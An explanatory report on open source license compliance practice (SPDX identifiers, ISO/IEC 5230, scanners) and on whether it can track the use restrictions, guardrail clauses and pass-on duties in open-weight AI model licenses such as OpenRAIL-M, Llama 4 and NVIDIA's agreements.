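# Can open source license compliance tools track the obligations attached to AI models?

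## How open source license compliance works

Open source license compliance is the work a company does to follow the license terms of software that other people have published for anyone to use. Commercial products contain a great deal of such software, so companies track which outside components they use, which license covers each one, and what that license requires. Standard license names, scanning software and an international standard help them do this. AI developers now publish trained models in much the same way, as free downloads with a license attached. Some of those licenses forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or disinformation, or forbid removing the model's safeguards. The compliance tools were developed for open source software, whose licenses contain no such terms.

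### Permissive and copyleft licenses

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy and change it, and a license is the author's permission for others to do so. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source License Best Practices*, an author who states no license typically keeps all rights, even when anyone can read the code online.

The Linux Foundation's *Compliance Dictionary for Developers* distinguishes license conditions ("you may do X if you do Y") from license restrictions ("you may not do X"). In the broad sense, "obligation" covers both, meaning anything a license requires or forbids as a term of using, changing or passing on the work. Compliance staff often use the word only for conditions, because they rarely encounter restrictions in open source software.

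Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, ask for little. Someone who passes the code on must keep the copyright notice and the license text with it, and may otherwise build it into a closed commercial product. Copyleft licenses ask for more. Whoever distributes a work derived from copyleft code must offer the source code too, under the same license, so that the next person receives the same freedoms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Strong copyleft reaches the whole program that contains the code, while weak copyleft usually stops at the edge of a file or a library. The OpenChain Korea Work Group's *ISO/IEC 5230 Conformance Guide*, a manual for companies seeking certification, sets out the common licenses in a summary table, from which these rows come:

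| License | Type | Keep notices | Offer source code | Same license for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | permissive | yes | no | no |
| Apache-2.0 | permissive | yes | no | no |
| MPL-2.0 | weak copyleft | yes | for the covered files | for the covered files |
| LGPL-2.1 | weak copyleft | yes | for the library | for the library |
| GPL-2.0 | strong copyleft | yes | on distribution | yes |
| AGPL-3.0 | strong copyleft | yes | on distribution and on network use | yes |

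### Why distribution matters

Most of these duties begin when a company distributes the software to others. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* explains that a firm may modify a GPL program and run its own version internally without publishing anything. Once it releases that version to the public, it must make the modified source available to the program's users. Under version 3, the *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*, people may make and run covered works "without conditions so long as your license otherwise remains in force", provided they do not pass those works on. The *Source Code Release FAQ* of the GPL Violations project, which grew out of more than sixty successful enforcements, says the duties start when a company distributes the program in executable form.

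When a license obligation starts with distribution, anyone with a copy of the product can check compliance by looking for the notices and asking for the source. The company can check before release by comparing its list of components with the package's contents. Compliance with the AGPL is harder to check because the license also covers programs that people use over a network. That software stays on the operator's server, so an outsider has to work out what is running from how the service behaves.

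The scope of compliance programs follows the same logic. The OpenChain Korea Work Group's sample policy excludes software that a company uses only internally, although a separate review may apply. This makes sense for GPL code, because internal use triggers almost no obligations.

### Criterion 6 and the question of purpose

The Open Source Initiative, which approves licenses as open source, maintains a ten-point definition of the term. Under criterion 6 of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a license may not keep anyone "from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor". The definition's two examples are business and genetic research. The official rationale is mostly that the drafters wanted companies to join the community and saw bans on business use as a trap.

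The rule also covers restrictions made for moral reasons. *The Open Source Definition*, a commentary in the O'Reilly book *Understanding Open Source and Free Software Licensing*, gives the examples of abortion rights activists who want to keep their code from opponents of abortion, and oil companies that want to keep theirs from environmental activists. According to the commentary, each such restriction, however well meant, shrinks the pool of possible contributors and so makes the code less flexible, less reliable and shorter-lived. The free software tradition also rejects these restrictions, but on principle. The first freedom listed in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* is the freedom to run a program for any purpose, without further permission.

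Criteria 5 and 10 also matter for models. Criterion 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. Under the Open Source Initiative's interpretation, a license may remind users that export law applies to them, but it may not include the export limits in its own terms. Criterion 10 rules out licenses that require users to click to accept, because code is also distributed in ways that don't allow a click. An open source author therefore often has no record of who has agreed to the license.

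Some programmers write licenses that forbid uses they consider unethical. A license term that forbids certain purposes is called a use restriction, or behavioral-use clause. The Linux Foundation classifies these "ethical source" licenses as source-available software, not open source, and warns that one component with a use restriction prevents a whole project from being used on fully open terms.

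Because the definition excludes such terms, compliance programs for open source have had no reason to ask what anyone does with the software. The summary table in the *Conformance Guide* has exactly one column about purpose, headed "Commercial Use", and the entry is "Yes" for all nine licenses. The guide also lists six common situations that a program should be able to handle:

- distribution in binary form
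- distribution in source form
- combination with other open source code that brings extra duties
- modified code
- incompatible licenses in one product
- attribution requirements

All six concern how a company ships or combines code. The international standard does call for companies to review restrictions alongside obligations and rights. In the sample procedure, though, a non-standard license or a limit on commercial use goes to the legal team, so lawyers handle use restrictions.

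A use restriction, such as a ban on surveillance, would also bind a company that downloads a model, runs it on its own machines and never distributes anything. A compliance program with the scope of that sample policy could leave the model out.

### Six steps, and one small library

The international standard for open source license compliance is ISO/IEC 5230. More than 100 contributors worked on it before OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project, released the first version in October 2016, and it became an international standard in December 2020, according to OpenChain's *ISO/IEC 5230 defines the key requirements*. Its 13 clauses require 24 pieces of evidence, many of them about training, staffing and written policy. Tracking licenses takes six steps: recognizing the license, listing the components, interpreting the obligations, carrying them downstream, observing violations, and enforcing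 the obligations. The standard is written for companies that ship software, so it covers violations mainly as complaints to answer and mistakes to fix.

The *Conformance Guide* uses zlib, a data compression library, as a sample component. Suppose a company builds zlib into a security camera's software.

**Recognize the license.** A developer or a license scanner (software that searches files for license texts) finds the license in the zlib package. The company records it as "Zlib", its identifier on the SPDX License List, a public list of short standard names for license texts.

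The company adds zlib to its software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of all the product's components. The sample entry gives the version, 1.2.13, the download address, and a copyright line naming Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler. It gives the license twice, as the authors declared it and as the reviewer concluded it, and the two agree.

**Interpret the obligations.** The zlib license is not among the nine in the guide's summary table, so the sample procedure requires someone to read it and add a row. The license lets anyone use the library "for any purpose, including commercial applications". Users must not claim to have written the original, must mark altered source versions as altered, and must leave the notice in place when they distribute source. The reviewer can record that the license does not require publishing source code and proceed without consulting a lawyer.

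The company now prepares compliance artifacts, the files that accompany the product to satisfy its licenses. A GPL component would need a package of source code or a written offer to supply it. The zlib license requires no such files for compiled copies, but the guide has companies put the notices and license texts of all their open source components into one NOTICES file, so zlib's are included. License texts can also be printed, as in a phone manual that contains GPL version 3. The company then archives copies, commonly for at least three years after it last offers the product.

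If the company had altered zlib and published its version without the authors' names, anyone could see the violation by comparing the two sets of files. For GPL programs, the Free Software Foundation asks people who find a violation to check the facts and then tell the copyright holder. For companies receiving such reports, ISO/IEC 5230 requires a public contact for license questions, and the OpenChain Korea Work Group describes a first reply within 14 days and a final one within 60 as common practice.

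**Enforce.** Enforcement means a step with consequences for the violator: a notice, a takedown, an account suspension, a lawsuit or a penalty. A well-run company often acts before enforcement is needed. In the guide's sample procedure, an incomplete notice is a medium-severity problem to be corrected within seven business days, and undisclosed GPL source is a high-severity problem that requires an emergency review within 48 hours. If the camera maker ignored every letter, the zlib authors could sue for copyright infringement, as other open source authors have done.

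Nobody in this story has had to find out what the camera films.

### Open-weight models and Hugging Face

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, others can download and run, whatever its license. The weights are large files of numbers that the training process has set. People who download them often go on to make something new:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on fresh data, to specialize the model or change its behavior. Sometimes the result is only an adapter, a small add-on file that works together with the original weights.
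- **Quantization** stores the numbers at lower precision, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Each operation produces files that someone can publish under a new name and others can modify again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, quantized models for 4%, and models modified two or more times for 7%. A company may therefore be running a model that is one or more modifications removed from the one whose license its lawyers know.

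Most of this sharing takes place on Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes as the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. It hosts more than 3 million public models and 1 million datasets, and gained about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's fall report. More than 170,000 of the models derive from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. The chipmaker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the platform for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder.

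*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranges them in family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents. The trees vary widely in size and shape. For example, one trending entry in Hugging Face's *Models* listing, Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized, has about 2.2 million downloads. Its name describes a Qwen image model that someone has compressed and, going by the word "uncensored", stripped of its refusals.

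Downloaders learn about a model's origin and terms largely from its model card, a text file with a block of structured data at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field for the license and another, `base_model`, for the parent model or models. The platform can infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge only if the uploader names a parent. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, points out that naming a parent is optional and that nobody verifies the answer. It cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the platform have no documented parent.

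The uploader also fills in the license field, usually from a menu of common licenses. If none fits, the uploader enters "other" and adds the license's name and a link to its text. The documentation's example is XTTS-v1, a speech model from Coqui released under the "coqui-public-model-license".

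## What open-weight model licenses require

Behind the entry "other" a reader may find a license of a few paragraphs, or an agreement of several pages that makes a second document on the publisher's website binding as well. Three texts cover most of the range. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration on language models, wrote the Open RAIL-M license for anyone to use with any model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) governs one company's model family. In its Open Model License, NVIDIA (2025) makes the user's rights depend on leaving the model's safeguards in place. Their terms fall into seven kinds:

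| Kind of term | Example | Closest open source counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Meta: copies must carry a "Notice" file with an attribution line | MIT and Apache-2.0 notices |
| Naming | Meta: a published model trained on Llama 4 or its outputs needs a name that starts with "Llama" | zlib's duty to mark altered versions |
| User-number or regional limit | Meta: companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate license | none |
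| Use restriction | BigScience: no medical advice | none |
| Safety condition | NVIDIA: rights end if the user disables a guardrail without a similar replacement | none |
| Pass-on duty | BigScience: anyone who shares the model must bind the next user to the same use restrictions | copyleft in the GPL |
| Termination | Meta: after a breach Meta may end the agreement, and the user must delete the model | the GPL, whose permissions also end on violation |

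The Open Source Definition rules out user limits, use restrictions and safety conditions, so open source licenses have no equivalent terms. The definition bars discrimination against persons and fields of endeavor, and it requires licenses to allow modified versions, which include a model with its safeguards removed.

### OpenRAIL-M and its pass-on clause

OpenRAIL-M is one of the responsible-AI licenses (RAILs), which grant broad rights but add use restrictions that must pass to later users. The idea dates from 2018, according to *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). BigScience first wrote such a license for its own language model, BLOOM, and in August 2022 reworked it for general use. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, "Open" in the name means that people can reuse and redistribute the model freely,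 including commercially, as long as they pass on the restrictions. Some other licenses of the time, such as those for the models OPT-175 and SEER, also restricted behavior but allowed research use only.

The copyright grant resembles a permissive open source license, in that anyone may copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, and the grant is irrevocable. But Attachment A lists 13 forbidden uses. Some are activities a company would recognize in its own business, such as giving medical advice or generating information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Others depend on intent or effect. The license forbids spreading false information only if the purpose is to harm others, but it forbids any use that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the user intended.

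Publishers have edited the list of 13 restrictions. According to the RAIL Initiative, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a variant for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, omits two of them: the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated, and the ban on impersonating people without their consent, for which the original text gives deepfakes as its example.

OpenRAIL-M covers more than most software licenses because it defines two terms broadly. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, so a company that sells access without releasing the weights still has to meet the distribution terms. The AGPL treats hosted software similarly. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the licensed model's outputs to make it perform similarly, even if the two share no weights.

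Under the pass-on clause, anyone who shares the model or a derivative must write the use restrictions into the agreement with the next user "as an enforceable provision". They must also give that user notice of the restrictions and a copy of the license. They can otherwise choose their own terms. Someone could fine-tune an OpenRAIL-M model and sell it under a closed commercial license that includes the 13 bans. Labeling the same fine-tuned model as MIT-licensed would be wrong, because the MIT license contains no such bans.

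Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" when that use violates the license. The licensor may also change the model's output through electronic updates. These rights are practical for a licensor that hosts the model and can close a customer's account, but a licensor normally has no connection to weights on someone else's disk. The RAIL Initiative cites the paragraph as one possible response to misuse and adds that the response will depend on how the licensor made the model available. BigCode, the project behind the code model StarCoder, kept the right to restrict use in its later license.

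Paragraph 7 also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This conflicts with normal software practice, in which a company tests one release, such as zlib 1.2.13, and keeps using it. No clause ends the copyright license after a breach, and the patent license ends only for a user who files a patent suit over the model.

### Llama 4 and its acceptable use policy

A user accepts Meta's agreement by clicking, or simply by using or distributing the model. Suppose the camera maker from the zlib example wants to build in a Llama 4 model that describes what the camera sees. The agreement requires the company to:

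- ship a copy of the agreement and the "Notice" file
- display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation
- start the model's name with "Llama" if it publishes a fine-tuned version
- confirm that its products and its affiliates' products did not have more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release
- follow the acceptable use policy

The user count covers a single past month, so the company needs to check it only once. The first three items are ordinary release tasks.

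An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses, often in a separate document that the license makes binding. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the camera maker may not use the model, or allow others to use it, for military purposes or to infer private information about people without a legal right to do so. The policy forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure, so the company would need a lawyer's opinion before selling to a power station. Users also may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

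Near the end of the policy, Meta withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of finished products are exempt. A camera maker based in Munich would have no license for these models, and a reviewer who read only the main agreement would miss this restriction.

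The terms also change between versions. Meta banned the use of Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a June 2026 guide for IT managers, still lists such a ban among Llama's terms, but the Llama 4 agreement has only the naming rule.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

A guardrail is a mechanism that keeps a model from producing harmful output. Under the October 2025 text of NVIDIA's Open Model License, a user's rights end automatically if the user bypasses, disables or weakens a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". NVIDIA doesn't have to give notice, so a company could lose its license without either side realizing it. Meta's ban covers intentional removal of safety measures, but NVIDIA's clause doesn't mention intent. Read literally, it could cover fine-tuning that accidentally weakened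 the model's refusals.

The version of its license that NVIDIA (2024) issued in June banned illegal uses, such as unlawful surveillance, but had no guardrail clause. By April, NVIDIA (2025) had added one, with no exception for replacement guardrails. The October version added that exception. In December, NVIDIA (2025) published a separate license for its Nemotron models without the clause, and in April, NVIDIA (2026) published an Open Model Agreement that also lacks it. Neither newer license lists forbidden uses, though both require compliance with export law. Both grants are irrevocable and end only if the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the model.

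NVIDIA's "Open Model License Agreement" and "Open Model Agreement" have nearly identical titles but differ on whether a user may remove a model's guardrails, so a company that uses NVIDIA models has to record the exact title and date of the license. Another NVIDIA license, the Community Model License, forbids bypassing guardrails. It also forbids using a model's outputs to improve other AI models without written approval.

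### How many models have use restrictions

Many publishers want their own list of forbidden uses, and they can assemble one with an online tool, the RAIL License Generator. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 308 licenses made with the tool between March 2024 and May 2025. Users choose a research-only, proprietary or open license, then mark whether it covers a model, source code or an application. The tool offers 25 clauses, of which 10 are mandatory, including bans on weapons and warfare, on discrimination, and on altering a person's appearance or voice without consent.

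All 308 licenses contain those ten clauses, so only the optional ones reveal much about what publishers want. The most popular, on intentionally deceiving others, appears in 25% of the licenses, and one on activities that risk death or bodily harm comes last at 13%. McDuff and colleagues report that licenses are converging on common sets of clauses, though the tool produces part of that convergence. Research-only licenses were the most common type. Nearly half of the licenses covered source code, so a compliance team can find use restrictions in ordinary software components as well as in models.

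Licenses with the same aim can differ in scope. OpenRAIL-M forbids using the model to harass others, while Meta's policy also forbids promoting or facilitating harassment. A company that builds a chat service could comply with OpenRAIL-M but breach Meta's policy.

McDuff and colleagues also counted licenses across 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a license. They report shares of 12.1% for RAILs and 61.5% for open source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed models, because they add up to 73.6% and fewer than 40% of all the models had a license. Fewer than 5% of the 1.7 million models carried a RAIL.

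In the group's earlier count, from January 2024, 41,700 of some 170,000 repositories had a RAIL, or about a quarter. Over the next sixteen months, the number of models under RAILs nearly doubled, to around 79,000, while their share of licensed models fell by about half. The two counts group licenses slightly differently, but the direction of these changes is clear enough.

In the spring of 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk scanned the license labels of about 2.9 million models. Its *License Distribution on Hugging Face* reports that almost 70% carried no license. More than two thirds of the rest had a license that the Open Source Initiative has approved. Apache-2.0 was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came next. Some labels are wrong. RedMonk mentions models trained using Llama that their makers published under Apache-2.0 without the right to do so.

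A model chosen at random is therefore far more likely to lack a license than to have a use restriction. But companies do not choose at random, and some of the best-known models have use restrictions.

### The move toward unrestricted licenses

Companies now run many more open-weight models than they did a year ago. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the cloud company Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Over the same period, several leading publishers have licensed models without restricting how they can be used.

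DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attached use restrictions to its V3 model and then released its R1 model under the MIT license. Its more recent models also have MIT licenses, according to TechTarget. Google's earlier Gemma models were subject to its *Gemma Terms of Use*, and section 3.2 of those terms makes a separate Prohibited Use Policy binding. Google similarly switched to a standard license, Apache-2.0, with *Gemma 4* (2026), citing its "well-understood terms". The news report *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4* describes the change as a response to long-standing criticism from developers.

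Chinese models matter most here because so many people use them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen among the families with open source licenses and no use restrictions. Some models in the Kimi family and some from the French company Mistral have a "Modified MIT License". RedMonk considers these licenses neither open source nor MIT because of the modifications.

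The terms a company accepts can also depend on where it gets its copy of a model. In its catalog entry *GLM-5.3 Flash*, for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NVIDIA applies its own Open Model Agreement to the download and lists the MIT license as additional information.

OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), a new license made for models, is also spreading. It is a Linux Foundation project that Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Meta helped to develop. It allows people to deal in the model and its code, data and documentation "without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Anyone who distributes the material must keep the license text and notices. The license places no limits on outputs. Under version 1.0, it ends for anyone who files a patent suit over the material, unless that person was sued first. Version 1.1 extends this rule to copyright suits.

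The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the license in May. NVIDIA announced at the time that it would use the license for future models in four of its families, and it released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) under it in August. That same month, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the Linux Foundation's behalf in *For Approval*. Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models already using it, along with models from Arcee AI and Poolside.

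Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that Apache-2.0 works as well. Fontana also expects some developers to object to the copyright clause, since it would penalize people who sue because they believe a company misused their open source code as training data.

Not every publisher has moved this way. Meta kept Llama 2's user limit and binding policy in its *Llama 3.2 Community License* and in the Llama 4 license. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a RAIL to an open source license and then back. In another RedMonk survey, reported by TechTarget, half of 40 leading non-closed models were only "weights available", a label for models whose terms may restrict use.

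### The dispute over restricting use

McDuff and colleagues made the main case for use restrictions in their 2024 paper. Legislation takes years and has to be general, while developers know where their own model fails. A translation system with a high error rate is harmless for recreation but dangerous for medical documents, and a license can allow the first use and prohibit the second from the day of release. The group also interviewed four people who had released well-known models or software under such licenses, and they described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about how others would use it. The paper argues that without a license that restricts use, many developers can only release with no limits or not release at all.

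The paper also claims that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because corporate legal teams make their companies comply with the terms they adopt. This is plausible for companies with lawyers, but fraudsters have no legal team to hold them to the terms. The clauses most likely to change behavior are therefore those that affect lawful businesses, such as the bans on medical advice and on work for immigration authorities.

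The Open Source Initiative objects to use restrictions in principle because it believes people should be free to run software for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues write that the spread of these restrictions was one reason the organization drafted its Open Source AI Definition. The definition, finished in late 2024, upholds the same freedom for AI.

Fontana's objection is practical. Most of these licenses are one-off texts with elaborate restrictions that are hard to interpret, which creates a legal risk that a real open source license does not. McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", meaning shared wording for common clauses with room for additions in fields such as medicine. This would partly address Fontana's concern but not the objection in principle, since a well-drafted ban on weapons work still excludes a field of endeavor.

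Mitchell, a lawyer who does not object to use restrictions in themselves, instead criticizes the license as unclear. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, written the year after the license appeared, Mitchell quotes the words "enforceable provision" from the pass-on clause and asks, "Enforceable by who? Not clear." In Mitchell's example, BigScience publishes a model, a second company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the second company had to act. It is also unclear whether the duty to "require" users to comply means that they must first agree to a contract.

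The license's drafters had answered part of this before Mitchell wrote. They said in their announcement that licensors may choose whether to enforce the restrictions, and that the restrictions deter misuse because a licensor could always decide to act. By their account, BigScience has no duty to pursue the harasser. Mitchell accepts that a credible legal threat can deter people, but wants a license that strengthens the threat by requiring downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original authors, and by letting people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves. The drafters' answer does not cover enforcement by those people, so the person in Mitchell's example still cannot tell from the license whether they have a claim.

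## Naming and detecting a license: SPDX identifiers and scanners

A company has to know which license text it has before it can interpret the license. For software, standard names and scanners mostly automate this step, and they also work for models under Apache-2.0 or MIT. Most licenses with use restrictions have no standard name, and some depend on terms that the publisher keeps on a web page.

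### What an identifier stands for

The standard license names come from SPDX (Software Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project. Each entry on its License List has a short identifier, the license's full name, its text and a permanent web address, as SPDX explains in its FAQ. Many developers put the identifier in a one-line tag at the top of a source file, such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: Zlib`. Version 3.28.0 of the list, released on February 20, 2026, has 727 entries, according to spdx_expression's *SPDX License List Data*, the notes to a software library that includes a copy. SPDX has deprecated 32 of them, which remain valid in old documents but should not be used in new ones. A separate list holds 84 exceptions, short texts that grant extra permissions on top of a license.

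An SPDX identifier stands for one license text, with small variations allowed. Fedora's *SPDX License Expressions*, a guide for people who package software for that Linux distribution, describes the entries as templates that several texts can match. Capitalization, spacing and bullet style don't affect the match. The template marks some passages as replaceable, such as the author's name, and others as omittable. In an example from SPDX's matching rules, a pattern accepts up to 200 characters of any kind after the word "copyright". The rest of the text has to be the same, except for words on a list of equivalents.

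The two versions of OpenMDW show why strict matching is useful. In SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, only the title line can be omitted. Version 1.1 added the words "or copyright" to cover copyright suits, leaving more than 99% of the text unchanged. Under the matching rules, version 1.1 still cannot use version 1.0's identifier.

Strict matching suits licenses that stay the same for decades better than it suits responsible-AI licenses, which publishers edit. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, with its shortened list of bans, would need its own entry, as would each distinct combination of clauses that the RAIL License Generator produces.

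### Which model licenses are on the list

SPDX has a legal team of lawyers, engineers and other volunteers who decide what joins the list. SPDX names three of the main factors in its FAQ:

- significant projects use the license
- the license is free and open, or at least makes the source code available
- its text is understandable and stable, so nobody is still drafting it

A license that restricts how software is used can still be on the SPDX license list. An old draft of the rules, SPDX's *Overview and License Inclusion Guidelines (draft for review)*, admitted only licenses that substantially met the Open Source Definition. According to SPDX's *License list v3.9 released*, version 3.9 was the first release under revised principles. It added a license that allows only noncommercial use and the Hippocratic License 2.1, an "ethical source" license that forbids using the software to violate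 human rights. The list also includes variants of the BSD license called "No Military" and "No Nuclear".

Even so, the table contains only one license written for AI models, OpenMDW-1.0, which has no use restrictions. The Llama, Gemma and NVIDIA licenses and all the RAILs are missing. Version 1.1 of OpenMDW was not on the list in August 2026 either, although NVIDIA was already using it. Dolan expected to submit it to SPDX while the Open Source Initiative reviewed it.

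The published criteria suggest two obstacles for the other licenses. One is the need for a stable text, since NVIDIA has repeatedly revised its Open Model License. The other is that the alternative to being open is making source code available, which fits programs better than files of trained parameters. Licenses already in a major Linux distribution have an easier path, because SPDX's procedure for applicants, *Request new license*, treats them as having met two of the most important factors. Llama's licenses can't take that path, because distributions that accept only open source terms won't package Llama models.

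Hugging Face handles the gap with its own license tags. They include many of the SPDX identifiers in lower case, such as `apache-2.0`, and names for popular model licenses, such as `llama3.1`, `gemma` and `openrail`. Developers can filter a search by these tags, including those for licenses that SPDX doesn't list. But the tags have no matching rules. The tag `openrail` covers a whole family of licenses, so a reader can't tell from it which bans apply. The platform displays whatever the uploader entered, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

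### An expression for a product with a Llama model in it

Products contain components under many licenses, and SPDX has a small language for combining the identifiers. SPDX's specification defines these parts:

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `AND` | all of these licenses apply at once | `LGPL-2.1-only AND MIT` |
| `OR` | the recipient chooses one | `LGPL-2.1-only OR MIT` |
| `WITH` | the license comes with additional text | `GPL-2.0-or-later WITH Bison-exception-2.2` |
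| `+` | this version or any later one | `CDDL-1.0+` |
| `LicenseRef-` | a license that is not on the list, under a name the document's author invents | `LicenseRef-23` |
| `AdditionRef-` | the same, for additional text | used after `WITH` |

Two special words, `NONE` and `NOASSERTION`, stand for the absence of a license and for the absence of any claim about one.

Suppose the camera maker's software contains zlib, a video library whose author offers a choice between LGPL-2.1 and MIT, and a fine-tuned Llama 4 model. The company could write:

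`Zlib AND (LGPL-2.1-only OR MIT) AND LicenseRef-Llama-4-Community WITH AdditionRef-Llama-4-Use-Policy`

`WITH` binds more tightly than `AND`, so the use policy attaches only to the Llama license. `AND` binds more tightly than `OR`, so without the parentheses the expression would let a user choose either Zlib plus LGPL-2.1, or MIT plus the Llama license and its policy. A program that picked the first option would drop Meta's terms from the record, even though the syntax was valid.

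Meta's policy needs a user-defined `AdditionRef-` because it removes permissions, so it is unlikely to qualify for the official list of exceptions, which add them. The specification has a looser rule for user-defined additions, which "might or might not modify the original license terms".

A program can read this expression and look up `Zlib`, `LGPL-2.1-only` and `MIT`. The two Llama names have meaning only in the document that defines them. Another supplier might call the same agreement `LicenseRef-Meta-Llama4`, and a program comparing the two records would treat them as different licenses. Fedora's records had a similar duplicate. In February 2026 its maintainers removed the name `LicenseRef-Romio` because it had the same text as the listed license `mpich2`, according to a package changelog on Oracle's software server.

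A reader also can't tell from a `LicenseRef-` name what sort of license it refers to, so someone has to read the license itself. Dolan recommends using `LicenseRef-OpenMDW-1.1` for OpenMDW 1.1, which permits any use, until SPDX lists that license. The company's name for the Llama agreement has the same form, but that agreement binds licensees to a long list of bans.

### When the text is a web page

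The zlib license in the company's archive will be the same in ten years, but Meta's acceptable use policy may change. Its opening paragraph gives a web address for "the most recent copy of this policy", and Meta can edit that page at any time. ScanCode, a widely used open source license scanner, has a public database of the texts it recognizes, ScanCode LicenseDB, whose entry *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* stores one copy of the policy. If Meta changed the page tomorrow, the files in the camera maker's repository would stay the same, and so would the scan result.

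The company can reduce this problem by archiving a dated copy of the policy with each product release and regularly comparing it with the live page. This is ordinary web monitoring, which a license scanner doesn't do. If the texts differ, a lawyer still has to decide which version binds a company that downloaded the model under the older one. An SPDX identifier at least shows the lawyer exactly which words were in force, unlike a tag such as `llama4` or a link in a model card.

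### Why the list has so little data about each license

A field on the SPDX list for "contains use restrictions" would help compliance teams a good deal. The list's table has two yes-or-no columns, for whether the Free Software Foundation considers the license free and whether the Open Source Initiative has approved it. Neither can substitute for such a field, because both are blank for OpenMDW-1.0, which allows any use, and for Hippocratic-2.1, which forbids human rights abuses. A company that automatically rejects every license without the Open Source Initiative's approval would treat these two the same way.

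In December 2025, members of SPDX's technical mailing list discussed adding fields to the license list. Peter Monks, who builds license tools, wanted data for tool builders like himself, such as the fact that Apache-1.0, Apache-1.1 and Apache-2.0 are successive versions of one license. Arthit Suriyawongkul added a request from the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project that grades how open a model release is. The framework needs a field showing whether a license is meant for code, data or documentation, and its own copy of the list already had one.

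In the thread *Expression of interest*, Gary O'Neall replied that he had seen little resistance to new fields but a lot to having the legal team maintain what goes into them. He recalled that upkeep takes effort, especially if the data can change over time, and that the team doesn't want SPDX's data to endorse one legal opinion when opinions vary. He said he was recalling past meetings and might not have represented the others' views accurately.

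Both reasons apply more strongly to use restrictions than to the fields Monks had in mind. The order of the Apache versions is a fact, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure covers a camera at a power station, and the answer may change when Meta edits its policy. SPDX has long avoided such judgments. The old inclusion guidelines state that its goal is not "to provide legal interpretations".

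Despite the resistance, O'Neall said, data that a well-established outside organization maintains is relatively easy to add, and he could not remember SPDX rejecting any. SPDX fills the two existing columns this way, by copying judgments from the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. O'Neall put the framework's request in the same group. A field for use restrictions would need a similar organization, willing to read each new model license and stand by its reading. Others maintain databases of license obligations outside SPDX, but the list has no connection to them.

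O'Neall also mentioned that the producer of an SPDX document could attach data to a license. A company could then record its own lawyers' view of the Llama policy without asking SPDX to adopt it. He knew of no existing example but had ideas for how to do it.

### The Hippocratic License and the allow list

When a tool does recognize a use restriction, the usual response is to exclude the component. Fedora's *License Review Process* sorts licenses into three classes: allowed, allowed for certain types of material, and not allowed. None of these classes depends on what the user intends to do. SPDX listed version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License years ago, but Fedora had to create its own identifier for version 3.0, `LicenseRef-Hippocratic-3.0`. The changelog entry of February 27, 2026 adds it "as not-allowed".

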